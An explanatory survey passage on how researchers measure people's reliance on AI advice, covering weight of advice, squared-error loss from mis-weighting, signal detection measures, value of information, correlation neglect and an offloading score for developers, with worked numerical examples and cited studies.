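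## Continuous measures of a different kind

A continuous score does not always measure lost payoff. Some continuous measures record the amount of reliance, such as how far a person moves towards the advice or how much work they hand over to the AI. Others record the person's ability to tell good advice from bad. A researcher has to add information about accuracy and stakes to convert either kind into a measure of lost payoff.

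### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure this movement with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − own answer) / (advice − own answer)

A weight of 0 means the person kept their own answer, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the advice. On a question with two possible answers, every disagreement has a weight of 0 or 1, so the average weight is the reliance level.

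The measure comes from research on human advisers. Campagner and colleagues trace it to *Taking advice* (1997), in which Harvey and Fischer found that even experienced people took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. More often, people give advice too little weight, a tendency Yaniv and Kleinberger call "egocentric discounting" in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000).

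In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the weight of advice to compare algorithms with human advisers. They asked 202 people to estimate a person's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among participants who thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those who thought it came from other people. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so relying more on the advice made people more accurate.

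The same weight can do harm when the advice is worse. Suppose the truth is 100, a person's own answer is 80 and they give the advice a weight of 0.5. If the advice is 120, their final answer is 100, which is correct. If the advice is 400, their final answer is 240, an error of 140. The weight of advice therefore measures how far the person moved toward the advice, but it doesn't show whether they should have moved that far, or at all.

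Another experiment by Logg and colleagues included both good and bad advice. Participants estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, and that a North American or European Union government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year. The advice was 20% for the first event, which did not happen, and 12% for the second, which did. Someone who started at 40% on both questions and moved halfway to the advice would have become more accurate on the first and less accurate on the second.

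The ratio also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the person's own answer. If someone answers 100, receives advice of 102 and settles on 107, their weight is 3.5. Logg and colleagues, following earlier studies, counted values above 1 as 1 and values below 0 as 0. This prevents a few extreme ratios from dominating the average, but it treats people who move away from the advice as if they had ignored it. The formula printed by Campagner and colleagues uses absolute distances, so a person who moves from 80 to 60 after receiving advice of 120 gets a weight of 0.5, the same as someone who moves halfway towards the advice.

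### The cost of a wrong weight

Guo and colleagues' two losses do not cover compromises between two numbers. A researcher can calculate the loss from a compromise by choosing how to score numerical answers. A common choice is squared error, which counts an error of 20 as four times as bad as an error of 10.

Suppose that neither source tends to be too high or too low. Let e be the error in the person's own answer, a the error in the advice and w the weight of advice. The error in the final answer is:

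final error = (1 − w)e + wa = e − w(e − a)

If the person uses the same weight in every case, the average of the squared error is:

mean squared error = Var(e) − 2w × Cov(e, e − a) + w² × Var(e − a)

Here Var is the variance, the average squared error, and Cov is the covariance, the average product of two errors. Plotted against w, this expression is a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point at:

best weight = Cov(e, e − a) / Var(e − a)

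Subtracting the mean squared error at the best weight from the mean squared error at any other weight gives:

extra error = (w − best weight)² × Var(e − a)

A person over-relies if their weight is above the best weight and under-relies if it is below. The extra error measures how much accuracy they lose as a result. Each answer is the truth plus an error, so the truth cancels when one answer is subtracted from the other, and Var(e − a) is the variance of the difference between the person's answer and the advice. A researcher can measure this difference without knowing the truth, but needs the truth to find the best weight.

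If the two errors are unrelated, the best weight is Var(e) / [Var(e) + Var(a)]. The table gives results for a person whose own errors have a standard deviation of 10.

| Spread of the AI's errors | Best weight | Lowest mean squared error | Extra error from fully accepting the advice | Extra error from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 20 | 5 | 80 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 90 | 810 | 10 |

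Full acceptance has a weight of 1 in every row, but its cost ranges from 5 to 810.

The middle row shows how numerical answers differ from two-answer questions. In Guo and colleagues' situation A, where the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right, choosing the wrong source barely reduces expected performance. In the middle row, the two sources are also equally accurate, but choosing either one doubles the mean squared error compared with averaging them, because averaging cancels some of their errors. *Seeking advice* reviews earlier work and describes averaging as usually the most successful strategy, though people use it only some of the time.

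Squared error doesn't suit every task. If an overdose is worse than an equally large underdose, for example, the researcher needs a different payoff, and this formula no longer gives the loss.

### What an average weight hides

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, note that weights of advice typically cluster at 0, at 1 and in between. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the participants ignored the advice and half adopted it. If the participants' initial estimates and the advice have unbiased, independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, the mean squared error is 50 in the first case and 100 in the second.

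Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model two stages. People first decide whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and those who compromise then decide how far to move. When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed Logg and colleagues' data, they found that the preference for algorithms came from the first stage, where people were more likely to adopt an algorithm's advice outright.

How researchers average the weights can change which source appears to have more influence. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people revised forecasts after receiving advice.

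| Source of advice | Average of individual weights | Single weight fitted to all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The human expert ranks first by one method and the enterprise AI by the other. The fitted weight depends more on rounds in which the advice was far from the person's first forecast. Suppose someone ignores advice that is 10 units away and moves 80 units towards advice that is 100 units away. Their average weight is 0.4, but the single weight that best fits both revisions is 0.79. The fitted weight is more relevant to squared error, because the same error in the weight adds more squared error when the gap is large. Neither method shows which source deserved more weight.

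Logg and colleagues ran an experiment with 671 participants to compare the weight people gave advice with the best weight they could have given it. Some participants received the estimate of one randomly chosen person, and others received an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the person (0.34 against 0.24), but they also under-relied on it more, because the best weight was about 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person. They fell short by 0.66 with the algorithm and 0.26 with the person.

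The squared-error formula gives the extra error that comes from weighting advice imperfectly. The calculation assumes that individual errors are independent and have a spread of 10, and that people's weights are unrelated to the size of the gap. It also accounts for how much the weights varied between participants. The extra error is about 28 with the single person's advice and 55 with the algorithm's, but the total mean squared error is about 78 with the person's advice and 55 with the algorithm's. Participants wasted more of the algorithm's advice but still gained more from it, because it was so much better. The algorithm's advantage would be smaller if the 314 people tended to make the same mistake, since averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares.

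### Ability and readiness to accept

Some researchers, cited by Raees and Papangelis, define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Signal detection theory separates this ability (d′) from a person's general readiness to accept advice (c, which is negative for someone who leans towards accepting it).

Unlike Guo and colleagues' discrimination loss and reliance loss, d′ and c are not amounts of payoff, so they can stay the same while the amount of payoff a person loses through their choices changes.

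Suppose someone has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, so they accept 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice. They disagree with an AI 100 times on two-answer questions, and the AI is right in 90 of those cases. The table compares them with someone who has the same d′ but accepts advice more readily.

| | c = 0 | c = −1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 14.3 | 1.6 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 1.6 | 5.4 |
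| Loss if each error loses 1 | 15.9 | 7.0 |
| Loss if accepting wrong advice loses 9 and rejecting right advice loses 1 | 28.6 | 50.1 |

If both errors are equally bad, the person with no lean either way loses more than twice as much as the other. If accepting wrong advice is nine times as bad, having no lean is the better policy. Under the theory's usual assumption of two equally wide bell curves, the best value of c is:

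best c = (1/d′) × ln[(Pr(advice wrong) / Pr(advice right)) × (harm of accepting wrong advice / harm of rejecting right advice)]

With equal harms, this gives ½ × ln(1/9), or −1.1. With harms of 9 and 1, it gives ½ × ln(1), or 0. The theory can therefore account for stakes and the AI's accuracy, but the measured values of d′ and c include neither. A finding of "no bias" alone does not show that participants accepted the right amount of advice.

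However, c separates readiness from the AI's accuracy better than the reliance level does. The person with a c of 0 follows the AI in 77% of disagreements when it is right in 90 of 100, but in only 50% when it is right in 50 of 100. Their readiness to accept advice is the same in both settings, but they follow the more accurate AI more often because they recognize much of its correct advice.

Measuring d′ for one person requires many pieces of right and wrong advice. If someone rejects all the wrong advice, the formula gives an infinite d′. That would happen often in an experiment like the one by He and colleagues, where each batch of questions contained only two pieces of wrong advice. Researchers can adjust the rates slightly to avoid infinite values, but with so few cases the result depends heavily on the adjustment.

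### What the advice could add

Other measures concern the value of the information in the advice. Guo and colleagues (2025), for example, calculate its added value. This measures how much the advice could add to decisions people make alone, and how much useful information they leave unused when they decide after seeing the advice.

Unused information differs from lost payoff, as an extension of the paper's umbrella example shows. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day loses 50 points, and being caught in the rain without one loses 100. Suppose it rains on 20% of days and a forecast is always right. Someone who knows only the 20% figure should leave the umbrella at home, which loses 20 points a day on average. The forecast could therefore add 20 points a day.

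| Traveller's response to the forecast | Average loss per day | Value the forecast could still add to their decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Follows it | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores it and never takes an umbrella | 20 | 20 |
| Does the opposite of what it supports | 60 | 0 |

The last traveller loses the most, but an ideal decision-maker could work out the forecast from this traveller's choices, so seeing the forecast would tell them nothing new. A low value can therefore mean that a person used the advice well or that they used it badly but consistently.

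The value of information is more useful for choosing an AI. In an experiment, Guo and colleagues found that people's decisions improved more over their unaided ones when the AI's predictions contained more information that human judgments lacked.

What an AI adds depends on more than its accuracy. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients, and they use different evidence. If one of them flags the disease and the other's opinion is unknown, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag it, the chance is 83.1%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 50%, each source is useful only in combination with the other.

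Amin and colleagues also measure how people use the advice. They start with someone who makes the best use of their own information, and divide the effect of giving them advice into two parts:

gain from advice = what the advice could add − penalty for using it imperfectly

With squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between the person's final answer and the ideal decision-maker's. If the ideal answer is a weighted average of the person's initial answer and the advice, the penalty equals the extra error from using the wrong weight. The penalty combines over-reliance and under-reliance, so a researcher who wants to separate them also has to record whether each person moved too far toward the advice or not far enough.

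One cause of the penalty is correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose a person averages four thermometer readings, each with a spread of 20, so their average has a spread of 10. The AI reports one of those four readings. The best weight for this advice is 0, because the person has already used that reading. If they think the AI has its own thermometer, they will give its advice a weight of 0.2, and their mean squared error will rise from 100 to 112.

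Himmelstein and Budescu report that average weights commonly fall between 0.2 and 0.3, which researchers usually take as a sign that people undervalue advice. In the thermometer example, however, a weight of 0.2 is over-reliance. To interpret a weight, researchers need to know how accurate the advice is and how much of the evidence behind it the person already has.

Amin and colleagues calculate when this mistake outweighs the benefit of the advice. In their model, if less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, even someone who neglects the overlap does better with the AI than alone. With more overlap, advice from a weak AI makes them do worse than they would alone. In one of their settings, about two thirds of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's. The person then does worse with advice than alone if the AI's evidence is less than 68% as precise as their own. If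 it is between 68% and 110% as precise, the person with advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. Above 110%, the AI alone does better than the person with advice. These thresholds follow from the model's assumptions, and Amin and colleagues have not yet measured the overlap in real tasks.

### Answers that are partly right

All these measures are easiest to apply when people receive one piece of advice and give one answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that advice from language models often does not fit this pattern. A model asked to choose between two options may argue for both or recommend neither. A user may accept its argument for one option but choose the other, and it is unclear whether that counts as reliance. A response can also be partly right, so a user may sensibly keep some of it and reject the rest.

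In a long conversation, an early suggestion can affect how the user thinks about the problem and what they ask next. By the time they reach a decision, they may have no independent answer to compare with the model's. Raees and Papangelis find that most studies score each interaction separately and that researchers have paid little attention to how reliance develops over time.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that the weight of advice is the only usual measure of reliance that extends beyond a fixed set of answers, and it requires numerical answers. They propose several other things researchers could record, which differ in what they can measure.

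| What researchers could record | What it measures |
|---|---|
| How closely a user's final text matches the model's output or their own draft | Amount of reliance |
| How much of the model's output users adopt from one turn to the next | Amount of reliance, over time |
| How often users check sources or ask follow-up questions | Effort spent on checking |
| How often users rely on correct and incorrect answers, including planted errors | Ability to tell good advice from bad |
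| Whether users achieve their goal, if necessary weeks later | Outcome, which may also have other causes |

Researchers can compare texts by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other, or by how similar their sentences are in meaning. Suppose a model writes a page of medical advice that recommends 50 mg of a drug when the correct dose is 5 mg. One user deletes the extra zero. Another deletes one letter to fix a spelling mistake and leaves the dose as it is. The edit distance is the same for both, although only the first user has removed a dangerous error.

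To measure the loss from over-reliance or under-reliance, a researcher could divide a response into separate claims and set a payoff for accepting or rejecting each one. This works if the claims are independent, but one wrong assumption at the start of a plan can make every later step useless. The researcher would then have to set a payoff for the whole plan.

### How much work people hand over

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure reliance by the share of work a person hands over to an AI. They compare the number of steps the person took with an estimate of how many an average person would have needed without the AI:

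offloading score = (steps without AI − steps taken) / steps without AI

For example, a programmer completes a task in six steps, two of them with an AI's help. If those two would have taken six steps by hand, the whole task would have taken ten, and the score is (10 − 6) / 10 = 0.4.

Padmakumar and colleagues record keystrokes, mouse clicks and screenshots, and use software to convert them into a list of steps. A language model then identifies the steps that involved AI and writes out how someone would have done them alone. Human raters found more than 85% of a sample of these imagined steps plausible. But the score refers to an average person, so an expert and a beginner who use the AI in the same way get the same score, even if the expert could have done the work alone in far fewer steps. The formula also counts every step equally, however difficult it is.

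To test the score, Padmakumar and colleagues asked 40 freelance developers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The fraction of code from AI did not differ significantly (0.152 against 0.052, p = 0.072), and neither did participants' reported mental effort.

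However, a simpler measure, the share of steps in which developers used AI, also distinguished the groups. It was 16.4% with the one-hour limit and 9.7% with the four-hour limit (p = 0.03). The experiment therefore supports counting steps, but is weaker evidence that researchers need to imagine how the work would have gone without AI.

The offloading score measures the amount of reliance. A developer with only an hour may be right to hand over more work, so the higher score among developers with that limit does not show over-reliance. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that whether reliance is excessive depends on the user's goal, and they combine the score with an outcome measure. They chose understanding as the outcome because developers who don't understand their code may find it hard to maintain, and they tested it with ten questions about the application each person had built.

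Across all participants, higher offloading scores were weakly associated with worse understanding (a correlation of −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when Padmakumar and colleagues excluded a group of people who had moderate or high scores but still understood their code well. Excluding them was bound to strengthen the correlation, because they fitted the pattern least.

The excluded group may be more informative than the stronger correlation. Five of its 11 members said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build, and one described planning the work back and forth with the model. The group handed over much of the work but could still explain the result, so a rule that treated every high score as over-reliance would have misjudged them.
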